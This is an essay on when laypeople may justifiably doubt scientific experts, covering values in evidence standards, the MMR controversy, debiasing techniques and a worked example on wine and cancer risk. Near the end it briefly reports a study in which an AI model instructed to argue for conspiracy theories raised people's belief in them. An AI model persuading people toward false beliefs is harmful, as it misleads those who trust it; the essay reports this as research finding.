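If scientists' values affect how much evidence they require, a layperson has a reason to ask whether those values match their own. In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus distinguish basic trust from enhanced trust. Basic trust means taking scientists' word as a strong reason to believe something. It is warranted if the research is reliable, the scientists report it honestly, and the layperson has good reasons to think so. Enhanced trust is warranted only if, where public welfare is at stake, the scientists also weigh the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a claim as the layperson would, and the layperson has reason to believe they do.

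Irzik and Kurtulmus describe a professor with two honest and competent assistants, each of whom reports a student for cheating. The professor is most worried about accusing an innocent student. One assistant shares that worry, while the other cares more about catching every cheat. The professor has basic trust in both assistants but enhanced trust only in the first.

This difference in values also makes a report from the first assistant stronger evidence of guilt than a report from the second. Suppose one student in twenty cheats. The first assistant reports 60% of cheats and 1% of honest students, and the second reports 90% of cheats and 10% of honest students. A student is then 76% likely to be guilty if the first assistant reports them, but 32% likely if the second does. A professor who knows both assistants' standards can allow for the difference. Similarly, laypeople who know which error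 a group of scientists most wants to avoid can still learn from them by giving less weight to the answer those scientists reach too readily.

Irzik and Kurtulmus apply the distinction to the British dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor, published a study of twelve children in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, suggesting that the vaccine might cause autism. Irzik and Kurtulmus think a layperson who checked his credentials then would have found reasons to trust him. But by the end of 2001 the Medical Research Council had published a review that found no support for the link and described its experts' qualifications and possible conflicts of interest, so parents could have reached warranted basic trust in the consensus "with some effort". The press made that harder in 2002, when about half its stories gave the two sides equal space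 and 32% contained only information against the vaccine. *The Lancet* retracted the study in 2010, after investigators found that Wakefield had misrepresented the data and hidden payments.

Enhanced trust was harder to justify. If health officials wrongly announced that the vaccine was dangerous, vaccination would fall and the whole population would be at risk. A family that wrongly believed the vaccine was dangerous would put their own child in little danger, as long as most other children were vaccinated. Officials therefore had more reason than parents to avoid a false alarm. Irzik and Kurtulmus tentatively conclude that parents could reasonably withhold enhanced trust. The conclusion is tentative because they have no data on how either group ranked the errors.

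Parents' argument for demanding more proof of a vaccine's safety depends on other people continuing to vaccinate. Suppose a parent thinks a vaccine injury would be ten times as bad as measles, and an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching measles. If the vaccine protects fully, the parent should accept a risk of injury of up to 1 in 10,000. If an outbreak raises the chance of measles to 1 in 20, the same parent should accept a risk of up to 1 in 200. Measles broke out in London and northern England in February 2002, as newspaper coverage of Wakefield's claims was growing. Relying on other children's vaccinations also raises a question of fairness, because it leaves the risk of injury to them.

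A mismatch in values matters less as evidence builds up. As Douglas says, the consequences of a mistake have little bearing on a decision when there is almost no chance of one. A 2009 review cited twenty studies, from several countries and using different methods, that had found no link between autism and either the MMR vaccine or a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines. Researchers with very different attitudes to false alarms would have reached the same conclusion from those studies. A parent who still withheld trust because officials cared too much about vaccination rates would have given a small reason far too much weight.

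### Trusting information and trusting advice

Even experts who apply the right standard of evidence may give advice that doesn't suit the person receiving it. *Should I Do as I'm Told?* (Bennett, 2020) distinguishes epistemic trust in an expert's information from "recommendation trust", believing you should do something because an expert says so. In Bennett's example, a doctor tells a patient that resuscitation has a 20% chance of saving someone whose heart stops outside a hospital. The doctor then recommends signing a form to refuse it, because a failed attempt can be distressing. A patient who thinks life should be preserved at all costs can believe the figure and decline to sign.

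Bennett concludes that before people follow an expert's advice, they need good reason to believe that the expert, as well as being competent and honest, recommends it because it is in their interest. He uses "interest" to include things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as giving up smoking.

Public health messages often combine information with advice. Kelsall (2023) examines the recommendation that people ought to get a COVID-19 vaccine *because* it is medically safe and effective. A person can accept that it is both and still ask whether someone of their age, who has already had the disease, gains enough from it. Politicians who say they are "following the science", as British ministers did in 2020, make this question harder to ask, because the phrase wrongly implies that facts alone can determine policy. Values may have only an indirect role in establishing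 how fast a virus spreads, but any argument for closing schools has to include them directly.

Bennett suggests that authorities could earn this kind of trust through spokespeople who share the audience's values, as when the evangelical pastor Rick Warren supported action on climate change. He adds that this is legitimate only if the advice is in the audience's interest. Warren's support is a fair sign that a climate policy is compatible with evangelical values, but it is very weak evidence that the planet is warming, and listeners who rely on it for that are making a new mistake.

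### Is vaccine hesitancy about values?

Health officials often attribute vaccine hesitancy, or reluctance to accept recommended vaccines, to ignorance of science. In *Public Misunderstanding of Science?*, the philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues that hesitant people are better understood as rejecting the values behind the scientific consensus than as rejecting science. She accepts that the public misunderstands some of the science, but she doesn't think this explains the hesitancy. According to de Melo-Martín (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg*, a review of her later book, parents may accept that vaccines benefit the population. They want to know whether a vaccine is safe for their own child, which more information about population benefits doesn't tell them, and they worry about the rare injuries that officials consider acceptable.

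The book traces much of the distrust to medical racism and commercial influence on research. It also explains that parents listened to Wakefield because he seemed to take their worries seriously when officials dismissed them as ignorant.

In Bennett's terms, parents who accept the official figures but refuse the vaccine lack recommendation trust. Those who think officials are too quick to call vaccines safe lack enhanced trust. Those who believe officials are hiding thousands of injuries lack basic trust, and their belief is about facts. So is the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which no difference in values can make true. Goldenberg's account fits the first two groups much better than the last. She draws partly on the websites of parents' groups critical of vaccines, and these groups may describe their objections more moderately than many hesitant parents would.

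Values also can't explain every refusal of a vaccine. A parent who puts the chance of serious harm at one in a million, and refuses for that reason alone, must think the harm is nearly a million times as large as the benefit. That is conceivable for a disease the child will almost certainly never be exposed to, but not for measles during an outbreak. Asking about "my child" instead of children in general doesn't always change the risk either. If one child in 100,000 has a bad reaction and nobody can tell in advance which, then each child's risk is 1 in 100,000 as far as a parent can know. A parent whose child has an immune disorder has reason to expect a different figure, and a doctor can usually say whether the disorder matters.

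Goldenberg's account is still useful to doctors because it gives them a reason to find out what a parent objects to before answering. A parent who worries about a rare reaction needs to hear how likely it is and what doctors can do about it. Repeating that vaccines save millions of lives will only confirm the parent's suspicion that nobody is thinking about their child.

### Can anyone plead high stakes?

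Even if high stakes justify demanding more proof, a doubter can't justify rejecting a finding just by describing a terrible outcome, because the description provides no evidence that the outcome could happen. Someone who fears that a product could kill a thousand people might say a million instead, and so demand a chance of harm a thousand times smaller, but a larger disaster is usually also less likely. Fjelland makes a similar point about the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The principle applies only where there is some sign of possible damage, so ungrounded fear is not enough.

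Both sides of a dispute can usually claim that the stakes are high. A parent can point to the chance that a vaccine will cause a lifelong injury, and a health official to children who will die of measles. At Love Canal, both sides called themselves cautious while trying to avoid opposite mistakes. High stakes therefore justify demanding more proof only when doing so has the lower expected harm. Sometimes it is safer to act on an expert's advice with less proof than usual, as when someone may have swallowed poison and should not wait for a second opinion.

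### Do stakes affect what people know?

Some philosophers think that stakes change what a person knows as well as what they should do. Jason Stanley and others have defended this view, called "pragmatic encroachment". In a standard example, a couple plan to deposit a check on Saturday, and one of them remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on the deposit, it seems right to say they know the bank will be open. If they will lose their house unless the money arrives by Monday, it seems that they don't really know and that they should check.

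If knowledge requires more evidence when the stakes are higher, a parent and a researcher could have the same evidence that a vaccine is safe, and the researcher could know it while the parent, who has more at stake, did not. The parent would then be correct to say "I don't know that it's safe." Critics reply that knowledge depends on evidence and truth, and that high stakes only make it unwise to act on that knowledge without checking first.

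The dispute matters less for selective skepticism than it might seem. Both sides can agree that the couple should check the bank's hours and that the parent may ask for more evidence. But the couple's mortgage doesn't make the bank any more likely to be closed. Similarly, pragmatic encroachment could at most entitle a worried parent to say "I don't know", and it gives no support to the belief that there is a danger.

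### A higher threshold or a bias?

People with more at stake can reasonably demand more proof before they act, but the stakes shouldn't change their estimate of the facts. The heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiments had more to give up than other readers, so they could fairly have asked for more evidence before changing their habits. Instead, they rated the research as less sound, though having a favorite drink at stake gave them no reason to do so. Someone who is only setting a stricter limit on risk should be able to say, "I think there's about a 5% chance of harm, and for me that's too high," and should give the same estimate when advising a friend who has less to lose.

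High stakes justify demanding more proof only if the person considers both the harm of following bad advice and the harm of rejecting good advice. For example, a patient who refuses a drug because of its side effects may be making a good decision, even if a doctor would choose differently, as long as the patient has considered what the untreated disease would do. If the patient has never considered the disease, the stakes are being used as an excuse.

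These conditions still leave room for self-deception, because people can exaggerate how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A smoker who admits that cigarettes cause cancer may insist that life without them would be unbearable, though many former smokers once thought the same. The smoker may be sincere, and values are harder to check than facts, but the smoker can find out how former smokers feel a year after quitting.

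## How can people test whether their own doubt is warranted?

It is hard for people to check their own motives for doubting an expert, because those who doubt for a bad reason usually also have a respectable reason, and believe it. So most of the tests that psychologists and other writers recommend have people compare their judgment with the one they would have made if they had hoped for a different answer.

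### Imagine the opposite result

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reused the death-penalty studies from Lord and Lepper's earlier work with Lee Ross. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had the opposite result. Telling students to be objective did little to stop them from favoring the study they agreed with, but having them imagine the opposite result largely prevented this. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, found the same advantage. Together, the experiments had 150 participants.

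Telling people to be fair probably fails because they think they already are. Imagining the opposite result gives them something specific to check. A supporter of the death penalty who complains that a study covered too few states can ask whether they would have made the same complaint if the murder rate had moved the other way.

Scientists need the test too. For *Publication Prejudices*, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. Reviewers rated the same methods lower when the results contradicted their theoretical views.

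One weakness of the test is that people have to guess how they would have reacted, and someone protecting a belief can guess wrong. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz (2007) also warns that considering the opposite often backfires. In experiments he ran with Lawrence Sanna, people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently found it hard, and thought the actual outcome was more inevitable than people who had to list only two did. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. Two good reasons why an unwelcome study might be right are therefore a better target than ten. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* proposes avoiding the difficulty by giving people three counterarguments and asking them to think of more.

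The benefit may also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had started from a high figure rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 if they considered the opposite and 6.21 if they did not. Considering the opposite hardly changed their ratings of its service. The difference in cost ratings is significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. The problem that Lord and colleagues set out to correct may also be rarer than their experiments suggest. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people with moderate views to extremes.

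### Ask the same of other claims

People can also check whether they demand as much proof for claims they like as for claims they dislike. In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls a strict standard applied only to unwelcome claims an "isolated demand for rigor." He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells ranchers that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cow he took is no longer the cow they owned. But when he deposits the proceeds at a bank, he expects the banker to recognize him the next day as the man who made the deposit.

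For a scientific example, Alexander describes a "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. When a study finds that a minimum wage helps the economy, the czar asks for stronger statistics. When he gets them, he asks for a randomized trial, and after that he worries that other trials went unpublished. Then a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a nonsignificant trend in the other direction, and he declares the question settled. Nobody could have identified his bias from his objections to the first three studies alone, because good scientists make the same objections.

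Julia Galef, who co-founded an organization that teaches reasoning, proposes a "selective skeptic test" in which people ask themselves how credible they would find the same evidence if it supported the other side. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* (2022) recounts how she used it while writing her book, which argues against treating beliefs as positions to defend. She found a study claiming that people who defend their beliefs this way are more successful, looked for flaws in its methods and found plenty. Then she asked herself what she would have done if it had found that they were *less* successful, and realized she would have put it in the book. She went back over the studies she had planned to cite and dropped most of them.

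Finding a double standard doesn't show which of the two standards is wrong. Galef could have gone easier on the study she disliked, and she was right to raise the lower standard instead only because the flaws were real. People can also use the charge of inconsistency to dodge a good objection. If a critic correctly points out that a trial had no control group, the objection holds even if the critic has overlooked the same fault elsewhere. And a person may rightly ask for more proof of one claim than another when a mistake about it would do more harm.

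### When unequal treatment is right

In his review of Galef's book, Alexander describes a limit to her test. He asks readers to imagine that a prestigious psychologist has combined ninety careful studies and found overwhelming evidence that telepathy doesn't exist. Most would consider the matter closed. Then he says that the real analysis found that telepathy *does* exist. Readers who now look for a mistake have failed the test, but they aren't being unreasonable, because a great deal of other evidence counts against telepathy.

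His simpler example is a friend who reports seeing an animal in the California hills. He would believe her if she said it was a coyote, but not if she said it was a polar bear. Suppose she would report either animal 90% of the time if it were there and once in a thousand walks if it weren't. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of 900 for both animals. If one walk in twenty passes a coyote and one in a million passes a polar bear, her report makes a coyote 98% likely but a polar bear only about 0.1% likely.

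The listener gave the friend's word equal weight and still reached opposite conclusions. The test for selective skepticism therefore works best on the parts of a study that don't depend on whether the conclusion is plausible. A sample of 40 is just as small whatever the study found, so a reader can't justify objecting to it only when the result is unwelcome. But a reader may fairly suspect a *hidden* error more often in a surprising study, as Ben did with his source.

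Both kinds of judgment can appear in the same review. For *Are Reviewers Biased Against Unconventional Therapies?*, Ernst sent 398 reviewers a short report on treating obesity. Its two versions were identical except that the treatment was orthodox in one and unconventional in the other. Reviewers rated the orthodox version as more important, with an odds ratio of about 3 based on 141 usable replies. Reviewers who thought the unconventional treatment unlikely to work had a reason to rate the report as less important, but not to call its methods worse.

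Anyone can call an unwelcome finding improbable and demand stronger evidence for it. To do this honestly, a person has to be able to give a reason it is improbable other than not wanting it to be true.

### Would the same reason discredit sources one accepts?

Some reasons for distrust apply to far more than the doubter intends. Alexander often meets people who are excited by a new study claiming that some mineral cures cancer. When told that twenty earlier studies found no effect, they reply that the researchers may have been biased or that most medical studies are wrong. Alexander says these objections might be true of all twenty studies but might apply equally to the new one.

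Even someone with a very low opinion of medical research has little reason to believe one new study that finds an effect over twenty that found none. Suppose each study is right only 60% of the time, independently of the others, so its result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One of the twenty cancels the new study, and the other nineteen still favor "no effect" by 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200 to 1. Medical researchers have made shared mistakes before, as they did with ulcers, but a doubter has to identify a specific fault that the twenty share and the new study lacks, such as a dose too low to work.

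The same question helps with doubts about who funded the research. A parent might reject vaccine trials because manufacturers paid for them, but give their child supplements on the supplement manufacturer's word. The parent's objection applies at least as strongly to the supplements. To be consistent, the parent could distrust both or look for independent studies of each.

A reason for doubt can also be so general that it would discredit everything. Many psychologists believed in "social priming", in which subtle cues such as words about old age change how people behave, and much of that research later failed to replicate. In Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex*, Alexander worries that someone will ask whether scientists might be equally wrong about homeopathy. He can give some reasons why not, but admits he relies mostly on intuitions from years of watching how disputes turned out.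 Readers can compare the evidence without sharing those intuitions. The case for social priming came mainly from small studies of surprising effects, whereas the case against homeopathy includes basic chemistry, since many of the remedies are so dilute that none of the original substance is left.

### Say in advance what would change your mind

*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* describes considering the opposite as asking, before making a judgment, how we would know if we were wrong. Answering in writing makes it harder to change the standard later. Some evidence for this comes from a hiring experiment cited by Axt and To (2024) in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* People choosing a police chief tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the male candidate had, street experience or education. Committing to a ranking of these strengths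 before seeing the candidates eliminated the gender bias.

Committing to a standard of evidence can help even if the motive for doubt remains. Axt and To also describe a mock trial in which people heard something unflattering about a defendant and were told to ignore it. They thought worse of him but were no more likely to convict. Similarly, someone who has set a standard may accept a health agency's result that meets it while still disliking the agency.

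People don't always keep a public promise to accept a study's results. In March 2011 Anthony Watts, a prominent American climate skeptic, promised to accept the findings of a new temperature study at Berkeley "even if it proves my premise wrong". The study's leader, the physicist Richard Muller, also had doubts about earlier records. That October the team confirmed that the land had warmed about as much as other scientists had said. Muller accepted the result, while Watts objected to the period the team had analyzed and to its publicizing the papers before they had passed peer review. New objections can be legitimate, because nobody can foresee every flaw, but someone who raises one after an unwelcome result should ask whether they would have raised it if the result had supported their view.

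Like a dissenting scientist's objections, a commitment to change one's mind is useful only if some study could satisfy it. The result that would change the person's mind should also be unlikely if their doubt is correct.

Two habits described in Quillette make it easier to keep such a promise. Charles Darwin immediately wrote down every fact that contradicted his theory, because he had noticed that he forgot unfavorable facts sooner than favorable ones. Galef recommends planning what one would do if the unwelcome claim were true, because she finds that having a plan weakens the urge to deny it.

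### A wine drinker and the cancer warning

Suppose Nina, who is 50, has a glass of wine every evening. In January 2025 the US Surgeon General warned that alcohol causes at least seven types of cancer, including breast cancer. According to the advisory, 16.5% of women who have less than one drink a week develop one of the cancers linked to alcohol during their lives, compared with 19% of those who have one drink a day. Nina thinks the warning is exaggerated.

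She can also choose among other official reports, which reach different conclusions. In 2023 the World Health Organization's European office said that no level of drinking is safe. In December 2024 the US National Academies concluded that moderate drinkers had a 16% lower death rate than people who never drank, but that moderate drinking raised women's risk of breast cancer by about 10%. In January 2026 new US dietary guidelines replaced the old limits of one drink a day for women and two for men with advice to drink less.

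Nina has read, correctly, that former drinkers can distort this research. Some people stop drinking because they are ill, and counting them as nondrinkers makes abstaining look less healthy than it is. Suppose 10% of lifelong abstainers, 15% of former drinkers and 11% of moderate drinkers get cancer. If a fifth of the nondrinkers used to drink, their overall rate is also 11%, and moderate drinking looks harmless. The distortion hides harm from alcohol, so it gives Nina no reason to think the cancer warning is exaggerated.

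It does give her a reason to doubt that wine is good for her. In 2023 Jinhui Zhao, Tim Stockwell and colleagues pooled 107 studies and adjusted for such flaws. Light drinkers' death rate was then 7% below that of lifelong abstainers, a difference that chance could explain. But the National Academies also compared drinkers with people who had never drunk, and still found the 16% benefit. The dispute is unresolved, partly because moderate drinkers also tend to be richer and healthier in other ways. The dispute is mainly about overall deaths and heart disease, not whether alcohol causes cancer.

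Nina also remembers the scandal over a US National Institutes of Health trial that would have assigned 7,800 people to have one drink a day or none for about six years. Five large drinks companies had pledged about $68 million toward it. The agency ended the trial in June 2018, after investigators found that its staff had courted the industry's money and that the design favored finding a benefit. If 3% of the abstainers had developed an alcohol-related cancer in that time, and a daily drink raised the rate by 15%, a trial of that size would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting the harm. The scandal is a good reason to distrust industry-funded claims that a daily drink protects the heart, but not to distrust the cancer findings, which run against the companies' interests.

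Her objection that most of the evidence is observational is stronger, since researchers can't easily assign people to drink for decades. Genetic studies help a little. Pek Kei Im and colleagues followed about 150,000 Chinese adults, some of whom had inherited gene variants that make drinking unpleasant. Men with these variants had less cancer than other men, while women with them, who hardly drank anyway, had no such advantage. Former drinkers who quit because they fell ill can't explain this, because illness doesn't change which variants people inherited. But the men who drank typically had several drinks a day, so the study is only indirect evidence about one glass.

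The numbers in the table are illustrative. Nina starts out 30% confident that a daily glass raises a woman's risk of cancer. The middle columns show the likelihood ratios she would suggest to a friend who doesn't drink, and the last two show the ratios she uses for herself.

| Evidence | Ratio for the friend | Friend's credence | Ratio for herself | Nina's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of it | | 30% | | 30% |
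| Surgeon General's warning | 2 | 46% | 1.2 | 34% |
| National Academies on breast cancer | 3 | 72% | 1.5 | 44% |
| Genetic study | 2 | 84% | 1.2 | 48% |

The ratio of 2 for the warning already allows for the possibility that officials might call any drinking dangerous to keep the message simple. The National Academies' finding counts for more because the same report contained good news for drinkers, but it would count for even more if it didn't rely on many of the same studies as the warning. Nothing in the evidence justifies the lower ratios in Nina's column, which come from her liking for wine.

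She can catch this by recalling how she reacted to news that wine protects the heart. If she gave three observational studies a ratio of 3 each, her confidence in that benefit rose from 50% to 96%. With the ratio of 1.2 that she now gives such research, it would have risen only to 63%. She can keep her strict standard, but then she has to give up most of the confidence she gained from those studies.

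Some of her doubts are still reasonable. People tend to underreport their drinking, so women who say they have one glass a day may actually have one and a half. If so, and if risk rises steadily with the amount, actually drinking one glass a day would add about 1.7 percentage points to her lifetime risk instead of 2.5. She can also reasonably doubt that her wine will shorten her life overall. And she can accept the friend's 84% and keep drinking. Her expected extra risk would be about 2.1 percentage points, or one additional cancer among 48 women like her, and she may think the pleasure is worth that. Her enjoyment of wine is a good reason to keep drinking, as long as she doesn't let it change the 84%.

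### What changes people's minds in experiments

Few people will work through a table like Nina's, so researchers have tried to correct mistaken doubts for them. One method is to tell people how far scientists agree. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Participants who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate gave much higher estimates of the agreement (by 0.47 standard deviations). Their own beliefs about climate change moved much less (0.06 to 0.10), and their support for public action did not directly increase. An effect of 0.10 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The message worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, mostly because they had underestimated the agreement.

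In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on contested science and found a similar gap, with effects of 0.55 on perceived agreement and 0.12 on belief. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues also found that only part of the change in perceived agreement remained about four weeks after Americans read a message.

Contessa (2021), in *It Takes a Village to Trust Science*, notes a dispute about whether seeing the consensus leads people to believe in climate change or believing in it makes them more likely to see the consensus. Because the experiments randomly assigned who read the consensus message, they show that it has some effect. But the effect is small enough that most of the correlation in surveys could still come from believers being more likely to see the consensus.

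Answering people's specific reasons for a belief can weaken it, at least for conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and one as misleading. The results suggest that many participants had specific reasons nobody had answered, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that such believers are mainly protecting an identity.

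In a 2025 follow-up by Esther Boissin and colleagues, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The results for vaccines are weaker. Neil Sehgal and colleagues (2025) had 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain either talk briefly to a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, read official health material or do neither. The chatbots made parents more willing to vaccinate, but no more than the official material did, and their effect had faded after 15 days, while the material's lasted at least 45.

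A doubt may be warranted even if an argument dispels it. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that an AI model told to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as a model told to argue against them lowered it. Someone who changes their mind after a conversation should still check a few of the claims that persuaded them.

### How much can individuals do alone?

The philosopher Contessa thinks most advice on trusting science is too demanding for ordinary people. Even to "follow the consensus," they have to find out on every topic whether there is one and whether it arose from evidence or shared prejudice. People who give such advice also tend to assume that science already deserves full trust, even though company funding and a preference for surprising results make some research less reliable.

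Contessa argues that trust in science is largely a habit people pick up from those around them. One example is Aaron, who grew up in a religious community that regards science as a path to atheism. He will seldom hear outsiders' arguments, and his community has taught him to discount them. Costello's results suggest that Contessa underestimates how much arguments can persuade people who hear them. But Costello's participants had agreed to join a paid study, and Aaron might never have signed up.

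Contessa thinks a society trusts science when it relies on scientists without having to think about it, as dinner guests rely on their host not to poison them. Contessa's example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, manufacturers switched to substitutes, and most citizens never had to study atmospheric chemistry. Contessa thinks climate science fared worse because industries had more to gain by allying with politicians and broadcasters to discredit it.

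One success is weak evidence for a general rule. Industry had less reason to fight over CFCs because affordable substitutes were available, so Contessa's explanation doesn't replace the more ordinary one that the problem was cheaper to solve. The proposed remedies are still plausible: better science education, public funding for science journalism, a larger say for marginalized groups in what researchers study, and less dependence on private money. Public funding can expose research to political interference, as the upheaval at the CDC shows, so Contessa would let scientists and a range of affected people allocate the funds.

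Contessa leaves individuals only "basic" checking to do, and doesn't say exactly what that includes. For most questions, it could mean asking a doctor or reading what a few independent organizations say, then accepting the answer. The more demanding tests are worth the effort mainly when a person notices they would be relieved to find the experts wrong, or when someone who profits from their doubt encourages it.

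Good arrangements also depend on some people doing more than basic checking. Patients in the Tuskegee study trusted the Public Health Service in the unquestioning way Contessa describes, and the study ended because Peter Buxtun, a Service employee, kept asking questions. People with inside knowledge or local evidence, like Buxtun and the residents of Love Canal, can do more good by taking it to a journalist or an independent scientist than by privately deciding whom to believe.
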